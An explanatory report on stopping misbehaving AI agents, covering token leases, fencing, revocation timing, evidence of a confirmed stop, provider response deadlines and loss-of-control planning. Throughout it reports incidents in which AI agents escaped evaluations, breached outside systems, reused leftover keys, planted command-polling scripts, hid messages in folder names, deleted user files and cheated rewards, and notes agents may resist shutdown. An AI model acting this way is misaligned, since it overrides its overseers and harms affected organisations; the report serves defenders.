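An agent's access token works like a lease if the receiving service checks the token's expiry time and the identity system can refuse to renew it. The responder blocks renewal and waits for the token to expire. The wait is the same whether or not anyone can reach the agent.

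Short leases, like short-lived tokens, need more frequent renewal, but the overhead may be small. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements, a ten-second lease cut the traffic for keeping copies up to date to a tenth of what it would be if workstations checked the file at every use. The server's total traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. These figures come from a single workstation in the 1980s, and an agent's tool calls may follow a different pattern. Still, an operator that considers five-minute tokens impractical should measure the overhead before choosing one-hour tokens.

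Leases depend on clocks. If the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, the server may treat a lease as over while the workstation is still using it. Errors in the other direction only cause extra renewals. Gray and Cheriton therefore have the workstation stop early:

t_c = t_s − d − ε

where t_c is how long the workstation may use the lease, t_s is the term the server granted, d is the time the lease takes to arrive and ε is an allowance for clock error. If the result is negative, the workstation can't use the lease at all.

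This works because the workstation's software obeys the rule, and Gray and Cheriton exclude certain kinds of arbitrary misbehaviour from their guarantee. An operator can't assume a misbehaving agent will stop using an expired token, so the bank has to check the expiry time. The bank's clock may be slow, so the responder should add ε, the allowance for clock error, to the wait.

### Making the receiving system refuse

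In a critique of a locking method called Redlock, Kleppmann (2016) explains why a program should not be the only one to check its own lease, such as a time-limited permission to change a file. The program may freeze while its computer frees up memory, which has sometimes taken several minutes. If the lease expires during the freeze, a second program can get permission to change the file. The first program may then resume without detecting the delay and overwrite the second program's work.

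Checking the lease just before writing doesn't solve this, because the program can freeze between the check and the write. A request can also arrive late. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. Resuming a paused agent session can cause the same problem, since the agent may continue a plan that is now out of date.

Fencing makes the receiving system reject an outdated actor, even if that actor hasn't detected that it is outdated. In Kleppmann's example, the first program's permission is numbered 33 and the second program's is numbered 34. Each program sends its number with every write. Once the storage system has processed a write numbered 34, it rejects any write numbered 33. etcd, a database that programs use to coordinate their work, includes a small demonstration that engineers can use to reproduce both the expired-lease problem and this solution.

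In the example, the storage system rejects a request numbered 33 only because it has already received one numbered 34. If an operator copies the example exactly but kills an agent without starting a replacement, no request numbered 34 arrives, so a late request from the old agent will still succeed. The responder therefore has to raise the minimum number at the receiving system or send it a harmless request with a higher number.

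A bank is unlikely to check the session numbers of one customer's agents, but the invoice company can put a gateway, a small program, between the agent and the bank. The gateway holds the bank credential and forwards a payment request only if its session number is at or above a set minimum. To stop session 33, the responder sets the minimum to 34. This doesn't recall requests the gateway has already forwarded, and it fails if the agent finds another way to reach the bank.

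Google built a similar idea into Chubby, a service that programs use to lock files (Burrows, 2006, *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*). According to *Google Chubby Lock Service* (Nakata, 2021), a program holding a lock can ask for a "sequencer", which includes a generation number like Kleppmann's 33 and 34.

Chubby also lets another program take a lock immediately if the program holding it releases it normally. If that program fails or becomes inaccessible, Chubby makes the others wait for a set period. The invoice company could use the same rule, letting another agent take over the invoices at once after a clean shutdown. If the first agent goes silent, the company should wait until that agent's permissions have expired.

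Not every agent needs fencing. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that protect correctness. A timeout is good enough when two agents might summarise the same report, because the duplicate costs the company only a few cents of computing. The company needs a stronger guarantee if two agents could pay the same $48,000 invoice.

### When the invoice agent can last act

Suppose the identity system issues the invoice agent's last bank token at 9:58, valid for 15 minutes. At 10:00 a responder kills the session and blocks renewal. The identity system's clock and the bank's may differ by up to one minute. The bank checks the token when a request arrives but may then queue the request for up to five minutes. These numbers are illustrative, and the times below are on the identity system's clock.

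| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9:58 | The identity system issues the last token |
| 10:00 | The responder kills the session and blocks renewal |
| 10:13 | The token expires |
| 10:14 | The bank stops accepting the token, if its clock is a minute slow |
| 10:19 | The bank acts on the last request it accepted, after five minutes in the queue |

In general,

last possible action = I + L + ε + Q

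where I is the time the identity system issued the last token, L is the token's lifetime, ε is the largest possible clock difference and Q is the longest time a request can wait. Here that is 9:58 plus 15, 1 and 5 minutes, or 10:19.

The formula doesn't use the time of the kill command, so the result holds even if the command never arrived and the agent is still running on an unreachable machine, provided that the identity system issued no token after 9:58. It also holds if the agent gave the token to a sub-agent, because a copy expires at the same time. But if the responder kills the session and forgets to block renewal, a surviving sub-agent may be able to get new tokens, and the formula gives no limit.

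If the bank checks the token again when a request leaves the queue, the last possible action is at 10:14. Some services accept a token for a short time after it expires, and the responder has to add any such grace period. Q must be the maximum wait, not the average, because some requests will wait longer than the average.

The calculation covers only new requests to the bank. At 10:30 the agent might still be able to read public websites or change files on its own machine. Someone also has to cancel any payments already scheduled.

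Before an incident, the operator can't know when the identity system will issue the last token, so it should plan for one issued just before the responder blocks renewal. The wait is then 15 + 1 + 5 = 21 minutes. Five-minute tokens would reduce it to 11.

### How one forgotten credential changes the answer

The 10:19 result assumes that the agent has no other credential. If a sub-agent has a refresh token that the responder missed, and uses it to get a new 15-minute access token at 10:12, the last possible action moves to 10:33. If it renews again at 10:26, the time moves to 10:47, and it can keep renewing for as long as the refresh token works.

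A permanent API key is worse because it never expires. If an engineer gave the agent such a key in March to get around an outage and forgot about it, the agent could still use it next week. The responder has to work out the last time the agent could act with each credential and take the latest of those times, so a single permanent key means there is no latest time, even if ten other credentials expire by 10:19.

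Anyone with a stolen signing key can make new tokens that look genuine. OpenAI writes that agents able to do this didn't need to keep a program running in the target system. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July used key material left by earlier agents. After such a theft, the operator has to replace the signing key and make sure that every service rejects tokens made with the old one, because cancelling known tokens is not enough.

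The credentials that responders forget are often ones that nobody recorded. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents, recommends cataloguing an AI system's non-human identities in advance, including API keys, service accounts, the roles under which the system runs, and chains of trust between services. The chains are easy to miss. If the bank trusts the accounting system and the accounting system accepts instructions from the agent, the agent can cause a payment without holding any bank credential.

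### A checklist for a confirmed stop

The checklist below is a proposal based on the problems described so far, not a published standard. A responder needs all six kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | How to get it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The process has ended | Get the exit time from the hosting platform and check that no replacement has started | The parent has exited but its sub-agents haven't |
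| Services refuse the tokens | Try each revoked token at each service with a harmless request | A network fault looks like a refusal |
| Queues are empty | List waiting, running and scheduled jobs, then check again after the longest possible delay | An outside service holds another queue |
| Sub-agents and copies are accounted for | Match every recorded start with a recorded end | The list shows only agents that are still reporting |
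| A search has found no remaining scheduled jobs, new accounts or other leftovers | Compare systems with a record from before the incident | The leftover isn't running yet |
| Receiving systems' logs are quiet | Check them after the last possible action, and confirm that a test request appears | The logs are late or incomplete |

To test whether a revoked token still works, the responder should first check that a valid test token works from the same computer. If it does, and the service then rejects the revoked token as invalid, that is good evidence that the revocation has taken effect. A large service may run on many servers that receive the revocation at different times, so the responder should repeat the test. The request should only read something harmless, such as the account's name, because a test payment would go through if the token still worked.

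Responders can account for sub-agents partly by comparing the number of recorded starts and ends. If the platform recorded 41 starts and 40 ends, one agent is missing, and the responder should treat it as unreachable. A laboratory that is shutting down a model needs a similar inventory of the model's copies. OpenAI found one more active checkpoint on 29 July, six days after staff had reported shutting down the whole family.

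Software that an agent leaves behind is harder to find because it may not be running. In July, OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted container image, a package from which a platform starts new programs, with one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had used it, but the test system could have loaded and run it automatically if it had created or restarted the target program. A responder who looked only at running programs would have missed the replaced image.

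OpenAI's responders ended six pods (groups of containers) that the agents had created. The agents had also opened public entry points into OpenAI's cloud systems, which could have exposed some internal infrastructure to the internet. An operator therefore needs to check its network settings and accounts as well as its list of programs.

The Mitiga executive in TechRadar suggests looking for newly authorised apps, published packages, code changes, notes for other agents, and webhooks, which make one service contact another automatically when something happens. Notes can be hard to recognise. On 8 July, OpenAI's agents began writing messages in folder names, which a search of file contents would have missed.

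### Why the agent's report and a quiet dashboard are weak evidence

If a responder asks the invoice agent whether it has stopped and it replies "yes, all payments have ended", the reply shows that at least part of the agent was still running when it answered. The model may also have no information about a sub-agent on another machine or a request waiting at the bank. Because an agent may act to avoid being shut down, responders should rely on records that it can't change.

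Responders should also be careful when they use a language model to read the logs. NIST, NSA and CISA advise having humans verify the key facts and cross-checking them with models from a different family, according to National Law Review. The agencies also warn that an agent's output may contain text designed to exploit the monitor that reads it.

A dashboard may show no new activity because the agent has stopped, because the program collecting the logs has crashed, or because the agent is using an account the dashboard doesn't cover. Containment can also cause this if it cuts off the logs.

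The responder can rule out some of these explanations by sending a clearly labelled, harmless request. If a request sent at 10:20 appears on the dashboard at 10:23, logging works for that route and was about three minutes behind. If the request never appears, the quiet dashboard, like the unanswered kill command, doesn't show that the agent has stopped.

The bank's logs are better evidence, since they record a payment even if the agent's machine has stopped sending logs. But they cover only the bank, so the responder also needs the logs of every other important system the agent could reach.

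### How long to watch

Responders can't conclude from a lack of new log entries that the agent has stopped until its last possible action would have appeared in the logs. If the bank's logs can be up to 15 minutes late and the agent could have used the known tokens until 10:19, the logs can't rule out payments made with those tokens until 10:34.

Credentials and programs that nobody knows about require a longer watch. Suppose a leftover program acts at random times, once every m hours on average. The chance of seeing no action in t hours is

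P(no action) = e^(−t/m)

If a program is still running and acts at random times, the chance that it does nothing during a period three times its average interval between actions is about 5%. To have a 95% chance of catching a program that acts once an hour on average, the operator therefore has to watch for three hours. It would take three days for a program that acts daily and about three months for one that acts monthly.

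Real programs don't act at random, and a job scheduled for 1 January will show no activity in October, however closely someone watches. Watching is therefore a good way to find leftover programs that are still active, but the operator has to search directly for dormant ones.

For the invoice agent, the company could reasonably watch the bank account closely for a day and then check it after each regular process has run once, including the month-end payments. It should also set a permanent alert for any attempt to use the old credentials, which can then serve as decoys.

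Operators need to keep the relevant logs beyond the period of close monitoring, and the typical 90 days may not be long enough. According to TechRadar, Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Long after the operator has closed an incident, an outsider may report something the agent left behind, so the operator should be ready to reopen it.

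### Who can confirm what

When an agent is built on a provider's API, the operator can confirm that the agent's process, its sub-agents and the operator's own queues have stopped. The provider can confirm that the account has made no model calls since a stated time and that nothing is still running on the provider's servers. But a leftover script can send a payment without calling a model, and the agent may have a key to another provider's model. A provider's statement that the account is inactive therefore covers only one item on the checklist.

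If the provider hosts the agent, only the provider can confirm that the session and its sub-agents have ended, though the operator can test whether its own systems refuse the agent's tokens. A provider of open weights can't confirm anything about a copy on the operator's machines. In a laboratory's internal test, only the laboratory can check whether other copies of the model are still running.

Affected parties have to check their own systems. In the July intrusion, the agents installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that looked for new commands in a public dataset every five seconds, ran them and uploaded the results. Even if OpenAI had stopped every agent, the script could have kept checking, and anyone able to write to the dataset could have used the script to run commands on the servers. Only Hugging Face could confirm that the script was gone. The agents had also connected an outside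 machine to Hugging Face's private network, where OpenAI couldn't see whether the connection still worked.

The Mitiga executive points out that the agencies tell laboratories to revoke the credentials under the laboratories' own control, which leaves affected parties to revoke the rest. The operator should therefore send each affected party the account names, credentials, addresses and times it knows about, and ask for a separate answer on each. Specific questions, such as "Have you removed this account, and does your system now refuse this key?", are more useful than a general question about whether everything is all right.

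Sometimes no single organisation can confirm that everything has stopped. The executive's list of victims includes a security vendor and 14 other systems that installed a malicious software package. The site distributing a package can withdraw it, but copies already installed on other people's machines may keep running, so each owner has to check for them.

When evidence is missing, the operator should name the gap in its declaration. The wording below is illustrative.

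| What is missing | What to declare | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the agent's machine | Agent unreachable; it may still be acting | Block renewal at the identity system and calculate the last possible action |
| Token tests | Session ended; access not confirmed closed | Test each token or wait until the last one expires |
| One sub-agent | Main session ended; one sub-agent unreachable | Search for it and revoke everything it could have used |
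| An affected party's reply | Stopped in our systems; not confirmed in theirs | Phone a named contact and send the list of credentials |
| Part of the logs | No activity in the available logs; the period from 10:05 to 10:20 is unknown | Check the receiving systems' logs for that period |

The operator shouldn't lower the incident's urgency just because most of the checklist is complete. If the missing sub-agent has a token that can move money, the incident is about as urgent as it was before the responder stopped the other 40 agents. Each unconfirmed item needs a named person and a time for the next check, or it may stay unconfirmed after the team goes home. Even after a confirmed stop, restarting the agent may be unsafe because the fault that caused the incident may still be there.

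## What must the model provider do, and by when?

Suppose the invoice company reports to its provider that the agent has started paying a supplier nobody recognises. The company wants someone at the provider to acknowledge the report, which means reading it and taking charge of it. The provider should then reduce the harm its model can do, fix the cause, and warn other operators whose agents may have the same fault.

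A promise to "respond within 24 hours" could mean acknowledging a report, suspending an account or fixing a fault in a model. The first two can take minutes, but the third can take weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in April 2026 the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. These environments are the practice tasks on which a model learns from rewards. Staff flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated the flagged ones only once they were fixed.

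A single deadline for all four duties has to be long enough for the slowest one, so it gives the operator no protection in the first hour. A provider could meet it by investigating for three weeks and doing everything else on the last day.

Providers should warn operators without waiting for a fix, because operators can often protect themselves. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-written summary. The entry adds that OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand. A warning helps most if it names the permission to remove. Within minutes, an operator can take away an agent's ability to delete files, while a better model takes much longer.

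The table gives each duty its own clock. The time limits are illustrations, not law or any company's practice.

| Duty | Clock starts when | Illustrative limit | Evidence that the provider has done it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the report | The report reaches the agreed channel | 15 minutes | A named person has replied |
| Reduce the harm | The report reaches the agreed channel | 1 hour | A test request that should now fail does fail |
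| Warn other operators | The provider has reason to suspect they share the fault | 4 hours | They have a message naming the model version and what to switch off |
| Fix the cause | The provider identifies the cause | None, but a progress report every three days | Tests that used to trigger the fault no longer do |

### Arrival or confirmation

Suppose the provider has promised to reduce the harm within four hours. The company's report arrives at 10:00 on Thursday, and the provider's engineers confirm the fault at 16:00 on Friday. The deadline is 14:00 on Thursday if the clock starts when the report arrives, but 20:00 on Friday if it starts when the fault is confirmed. The later deadline lets the agent act for 30 more hours without the provider breaking its promise.

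Providers have good reasons to confirm a report before restricting a model. Many reports will be mistaken, and a few may be malicious, so a provider that acted on every one would often interrupt service for thousands of customers unnecessarily.

However, confirmation can take a long time even when the provider is trying hard, because a model may behave differently each time it runs. If a fault appears in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

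P(seen) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The provider needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs. At two minutes each, those runs take 100 hours if done one after another, or one hour if done 100 at a time. This assumes the provider can recreate the operator's tools and data. If it can't, the fault may never appear in its tests.

A provider may also dismiss a true report by mistake, and a deadline that runs from confirmation then never starts. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

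For the most severe alerts about its own experiments, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It waits for more certainty before warning outsiders. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said on 15 October that the company contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is "confident" that it has identified something, but he did not commit to a number of hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. The Australian government waited almost four weeks to hear from OpenAI after the company found the Medicare intrusion, and the 30-minute rule would have served it better.

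A provider can't apply that rule by pausing a whole model whenever a customer complains, but it can require less confirmation for measures that affect fewer people. To suspend the invoice company's own key at the company's request, the provider only needs to check that the caller is genuine, while to turn off a feature for every customer it needs some evidence that the fault is in the model. The deadline can then run from when the complaint arrives, because the provider can take a narrow step straight away while it investigates whether to take a wider one.

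### Restricting a model that people are using

A provider can reduce harm from a model it serves in at least six ways. The times below are measured from the decision to take each step. They are estimates and don't come from any provider's published figures.

| Measure | Reach | Likely speed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a key or account | One agent, or everything on the account | Seconds to minutes | Stops the operator's other products on that key |
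| Block a pattern of requests | Matching requests from all customers | Minutes to hours | Blocks harmless requests that match; misses reworded ones |
| Tighten a classifier | All traffic the classifier checks | Minutes to change its threshold; days or more to retrain it | More refusals of harmless requests |
| Turn off a feature | Everyone using it through the provider | Minutes to hours | Breaks agents that need it |
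| Return to an earlier model version | Everyone moved off the faulty version | Hours, if the old version is ready to run | Old faults return; operators' instructions may work less well |
| Withdraw the model | Everyone who gets it from the provider | Hours; longer to find every copy | Stops every process that depends on it |

Any of these can cut off an operator in the middle of a task. As with a session kill, the next agent may repeat a half-finished payment, and the provider can't see that risk. The harness may also treat the refusal as an ordinary outage and switch to another company's model, which continues the same harmful task. A provider can reduce both risks by returning a distinct error that means "stopped for safety" and by phoning the operator. The operator has to program its harness to stop safely on that error and not retry.

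Blocking a pattern works best when the harmful requests share something specific, such as the text of a planted instruction that is spreading by email. The provider can search for that text and refuse any request containing it. An attacker can evade the block by changing a few words, so it is a stopgap while the provider prepares a better measure. The block can also stop people who are investigating the attack, as happened to Hugging Face when filters blocked its own attack logs.

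A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that scores requests or outputs for signs of harm and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also produces more false alarms, which disrupt agents more than people chatting with the same model because agents make many calls per task. Suppose the lower threshold wrongly blocks one harmless call in 1,000. A person asking a single question will rarely be blocked, but an agent that makes 200 calls to finish a job has about an 18% chance of being interrupted, if the errors are independent.

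A classifier also protects only the traffic it checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. A provider that announces a tighter classifier should say which products and accounts the classifier covers, and test it with a request from each.

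Turning off a feature, such as a provider's built-in web browsing, stops agents from using it on the provider's servers but doesn't affect a browser that the operator runs itself. If the provider hosts the agent, a milder option is to change the harness or the standing instructions. In an evaluation it designed after the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked infrastructure outside their task during the ExploitGym hacking exercises. The rate could be more than a hundred times lower with ChatGPT's instructions and harness than with the research setup. An operator that writes its own harness and instructions wouldn't get the same protection automatically.

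A provider can return to an earlier version only if it has kept one ready. Some operators will have fixed their agents to the faulty version to avoid unexpected updates, and the provider must either move them without asking or leave them exposed. Anthropic has used the same remedy during training. In February it noticed signs of cheating in its Mythos Preview model early enough that it had to undo only three days of training. It then changed the practice tasks and resumed from the earlier state.

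Withdrawing a model is the surest measure, but it is also the hardest to order because so much else may depend on the model. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reports that leaders at the G7 summit discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to guarantee their countries access to advanced models. Withdrawal can also be incomplete, as it was when OpenAI overlooked a checkpoint in July. A provider is more likely to withdraw a model in time if it has already used narrower measures successfully and has a written rule for when they are no longer enough.

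### Missing logs and public weights

Some providers agree not to store certain customers' prompts and outputs, for privacy. If the invoice company has such an agreement, the provider can't look up what the company's agent requested on Thursday morning. The provider can still suspend a key and run a classifier on each request as it arrives, because neither requires stored records. But the company has to send its own copies of the prompts and outputs, and the provider may be unable to confirm the report without them. A deadline that starts only when the provider confirms the report would therefore help this customer very little.

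The provider also can't search old requests for other operators with the same fault, so it has to warn everyone who uses the model version, not just the affected operators. The search is slow even when a provider keeps every record. OpenAI is reviewing roughly 50 petabytes of data about its agents' past activity and expects this to take months, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). Lehane says AI flags material for people to examine.

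If a model's weights are public, the provider can apply the six measures only to services it runs itself. The deadline for reducing harm then matters mainly to the operator and to any cloud company that serves the model to others.

When a model's weights are public, warning operators becomes the provider's most important duty, but the provider may not know whom to warn, because anyone could have downloaded the weights and passed them on. It can post a notice on the download page and contact the large companies that host the model. An operator that depends on public weights should sign up for such notices before an incident and assume that no outside party will stop its agent.

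### What the companies have promised since the summer

OpenAI has published the most specific response times, and nearly all of them concern its own experiments. The technical report of 26 August describes monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions as it works. When a monitor finds something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page them at any hour. If they can't conclusively rule out the alert within 30 minutes of the page, they are expected to pause the activity.

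If the notification and the page are the same message, these two steps allow up to an hour between the monitor's finding and the pause. In July, by comparison, the first stops came five and a half hours after the alert. The hour doesn't include any time an agent acts before a monitor notices.

The default is the more valuable part of the rule. OpenAI's responders let the run continue after the alert of 27 June. The alert was not a false positive, so the rule would have required them to pause the run if the alert had counted as one of the most severe.

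OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company had used its knowledge of the incident to improve how well its monitors recognised this behaviour in old records, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch behaviour nobody has seen before.

The same report promises a protocol for misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour the developer did not intend. The protocol will set triggers for escalation by severity, name the teams that must respond, and establish who may pause an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. The report gives no number of hours for any of these steps, and says affected parties will be notified "where appropriate". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published the same day, adds that the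 company eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. For now, according to the technical report, it is working on software to end an evaluation when nobody answers a page "within a short period of time".

Anthropic relies on automatic stops, whereas OpenAI gives people a deadline. Anthropic's new classifier monitors cyber evaluations for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor every run and end any that goes beyond its scope. It paused outside cyber evaluations while it put these measures in place. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours the person alerted has to respond, and the testing rules don't apply to customers using its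 ordinary models.

If the classifier works, blocking an action in advance is better than a 30-minute limit because it prevents the harm. The limit is still needed for whatever the classifier misses, so a company could use both.

Google and Meta have offered less. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that their models reached real companies' systems during tests run by Irregular, an independent firm that evaluates AI security. In a statement quoted by TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, Google said it had notified the three companies whose systems Gemini entered and had worked with its testing partner on changes. Meta said its case involved neither an escape from a secure test environment nor an advanced attack. Both statements describe past incidents, and neither gives a response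 time for future ones.

| Company | Commitment | Time limit | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Notify its own staff of concerning activity | 30 minutes, as a goal | A monitor finds the activity |
| OpenAI | Pause the activity unless the alert is clearly false | 30 minutes, for the most severe alerts | It pages its staff |
| OpenAI | Publish an incident that is ready to disclose | 6 business days | Not clear |
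| OpenAI | Publish an incident needing a minor investigation | 12 business days | Not clear |
| OpenAI | Tell an affected party | "Immediately", with no number | It is confident about the incident |
| OpenAI | Apply severity triggers and decision rights | None | — |
| Anthropic | Block an escape attempt, end the task and alert a human | Automatic; none for the human | The classifier flags the attempt |
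| Anthropic | Have outside testers end runs that exceed their scope | None | The tester's monitor finds a violation |
| Google, Meta | No response commitment in their statements on these incidents | — | — |

Each entry describes one company's voluntary practice. None sets a deadline for acting on a customer's report, which is what the invoice company needs at 10:00 on Thursday.

### Warning people outside the company

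The publication deadlines in the table come from a framework that OpenAI announced on 16 September. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was introducing an internal process for raising safety issues. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and reviewers then put it on one of three tracks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Incidents that need a larger investigation, particularly those involving third parties, can take longer than the 12 business days, even though outsiders are most likely to need information about these incidents.

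The limits also take longer in calendar days because they count only business days. If the count starts when reviewers choose a track, and they choose it on a Friday, six business days take 10 calendar days and twelve take 18.

Even so, disclosure under the framework should be much faster than before. OpenAI discovered one of the six incidents on 9 August, another on 9 July and several on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. OpenAI therefore took between 38 and 114 days to publish them. It now says it will publish incidents before it has fully mitigated the behaviour, so that others can look for the same problem. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026) reports that an incident needn't have harmed anyone to qualify.

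An early warning from one provider has already helped another find an incident, before the full report was out. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first public statement on Hugging Face, according to a letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress. The review found an April incident that had gone unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic disclosed its findings on 30 July. If OpenAI had said nothing until its full report on 26 August, Anthropic might have started its review five weeks later.

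Google, by contrast, learned of the Gemini intrusions at the end of July and judged that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The news came out about seven weeks later. Google argued that Gemini had stopped itself each time, so its safety checks had worked as intended. Irregular had also told every affected laboratory about the shared fault in its tests, so the companies most obviously at risk had been warned. But Gemini had guessed a password and entered a real company's system before it stopped. Other testing firms could have made the same mistake with their own internet settings, and a private notice to Irregular's clients wouldn't have reached them.

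A public report about a model's behaviour also differs from a warning an operator can use. The invoice company's engineer needs to know the model version, what triggers the fault, which tools make it dangerous and what to switch off until the provider has fixed it. Publishing the exact trigger might help attackers, but the provider can usually leave it out. For example, a warning to remove permission to change bank details from agents on the affected version protects the operator without explaining how to cause the fault.

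Gekker and colleagues surveyed experts about possible AI security projects. The experts ranked better sharing of information and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Gekker works for Irregular, whose tests produced several of the incidents above, so the firm has some experience of one fault affecting several companies at once.

### Fixed deadlines or "as soon as possible"

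An operator can plan around a fixed deadline and test it with a drill. If the bank holds payments for four hours and the provider promises to restrict the account within one, the operator has three hours to notice the problem, make the call and cancel the payments. If the provider only promises to act "as soon as possible", the operator can't plan this way or test the promise, and after an incident the two companies could disagree about whether the provider kept it.

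The strongest argument against fixed deadlines is that they encourage hasty fixes. OpenAI quickly repaired its package service in early July, but the repair left the agents another way out. No external deadline caused that mistake, though one might have made it more likely. A provider rushing to change a model could also introduce a new fault that affects every customer. Deadlines may also delay work, since staff given 24 hours may not start until hour 20.

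This is a good argument against a short deadline for fixing the cause. It is much weaker against a deadline for suspending a key, because the provider can undo that in a minute if the report was wrong. The harm from acting too quickly depends on how reversible the step is and how many people it affects. Providers should therefore accept fixed deadlines for acknowledging reports, taking a first reversible step and sending a warning. For the fix, they should promise regular progress updates and keep the restriction in place until tests show that the fix works. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents did, so a provider's first tests of a fix deserve some suspicion too.

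A deadline also needs a definition of the incidents it covers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, reports that OpenAI has signed an EU code that sets deadlines, but not for events like the one OpenAI confirmed on a German wiki. A provider can avoid this gap by promising to meet its own deadline for any report that an agent may still be acting outside its task, whatever the cause turns out to be.

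The incidents of 2026 show the harm that delay can cause, but not how much fixed deadlines would help, because the companies mostly chose their own pace and there is little to compare it with. OpenAI now favours some outside rules. Lehane said governments should set their own notification deadlines within a common set of standards, because some governments want a deep analysis and others want to know at once. A provider could satisfy both by sending a short notice first and the analysis later.

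### When neither side can stop the system

Suppose an agent running on public weights copies itself to servers it rents with stolen passwords. The operator has no access to those servers, and the provider can't recall the weights. Only the hosting companies, or someone with authority over them, can stop the copies.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) plans for a far larger version of this problem. He uses the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't meet this definition because Hugging Face ended it by cutting network access.

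His response has two steps. Containment stops the incident by cutting off what the system needs to operate, such as data centres, networks or electricity, though the system may survive while contained. Threat neutralisation then removes the danger before anyone relaxes the containment. If responders skip neutralisation, dormant copies may become active again when the network comes back.

OpenAI's experience in July is a small-scale example. Taking the package service offline contained the agents, but the restarted evaluations used models that had already learned to look for ways out. After the intrusion, OpenAI also moved the affected models to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that protect them.

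Gruetzemacher recommends different kinds of containment for different causes. Accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to supervise, call for circuit breakers. These are automatic stops that people can quickly reset, like a halt in trading on a stock exchange. If a system is deliberately undermining human control, he proposes a planned series of stronger measures that officials authorise one at a time. For both kinds of incident the measures come in three classes:

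| Class | Accidental loss of control | Deliberate resistance by the system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolation, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, targeted isolation, other AI systems used against it |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response |
| 2 | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse |

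Incidents may be hard to classify by cause. The July agents coordinated in a way nobody had planned, which resembles an accident, but they also kept finding ways around OpenAI's controls. Gruetzemacher accepts that the categories can overlap. At Class 0, misclassifying the cause matters little, because isolating the agent is sensible either way.

At Class 2, a mistaken response could itself be a disaster. Gruetzemacher writes that losing power infrastructure could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. Yet he leaves detection and verification outside his framework, and argues that the response should still work when both are poor. That is reasonable for a kill switch that wipes out an hour of work. But nobody should shut down a region's electricity without strong evidence that the threat is real, so plans for the most drastic measures have to include verification.

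If control cannot be regained, no response will work, so Gruetzemacher proposes making such cases less likely in advance, through safeguards that rest on physical and mathematical limits and don't require people to outwit the system. His examples include hardware that prevents autonomous machines from acting without cryptographic authorisation, and physical controls that only people can operate for shutting down energy systems.

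Ordinary measures may still be enough for the copies on rented servers. The operator and the provider would send each hosting company the details they have, and the hosting company would contain the copies by suspending the servers. Before anyone restores the accounts, the hosting company has to delete the copies and search its backups for others, and the owners of the stolen passwords have to change them.

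## Which deadlines do laws and contracts set?

Laws on AI incidents mostly set deadlines for reporting to an authority. None of the rules below requires a model provider to stop an agent within a set number of hours, and few require anyone to warn the company whose systems the agent reached. An operator that wants such a promise has to get it in a contract.

### Reporting deadlines in December 2026

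The EU's AI Act has separate rules for systems and for models. A high-risk system is one used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as recruitment, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure, or built into certain regulated products. A general-purpose model with systemic risk can do many kinds of tasks and is among the most capable available. Providers of such models can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that turns the Act's broad duties into specific steps.

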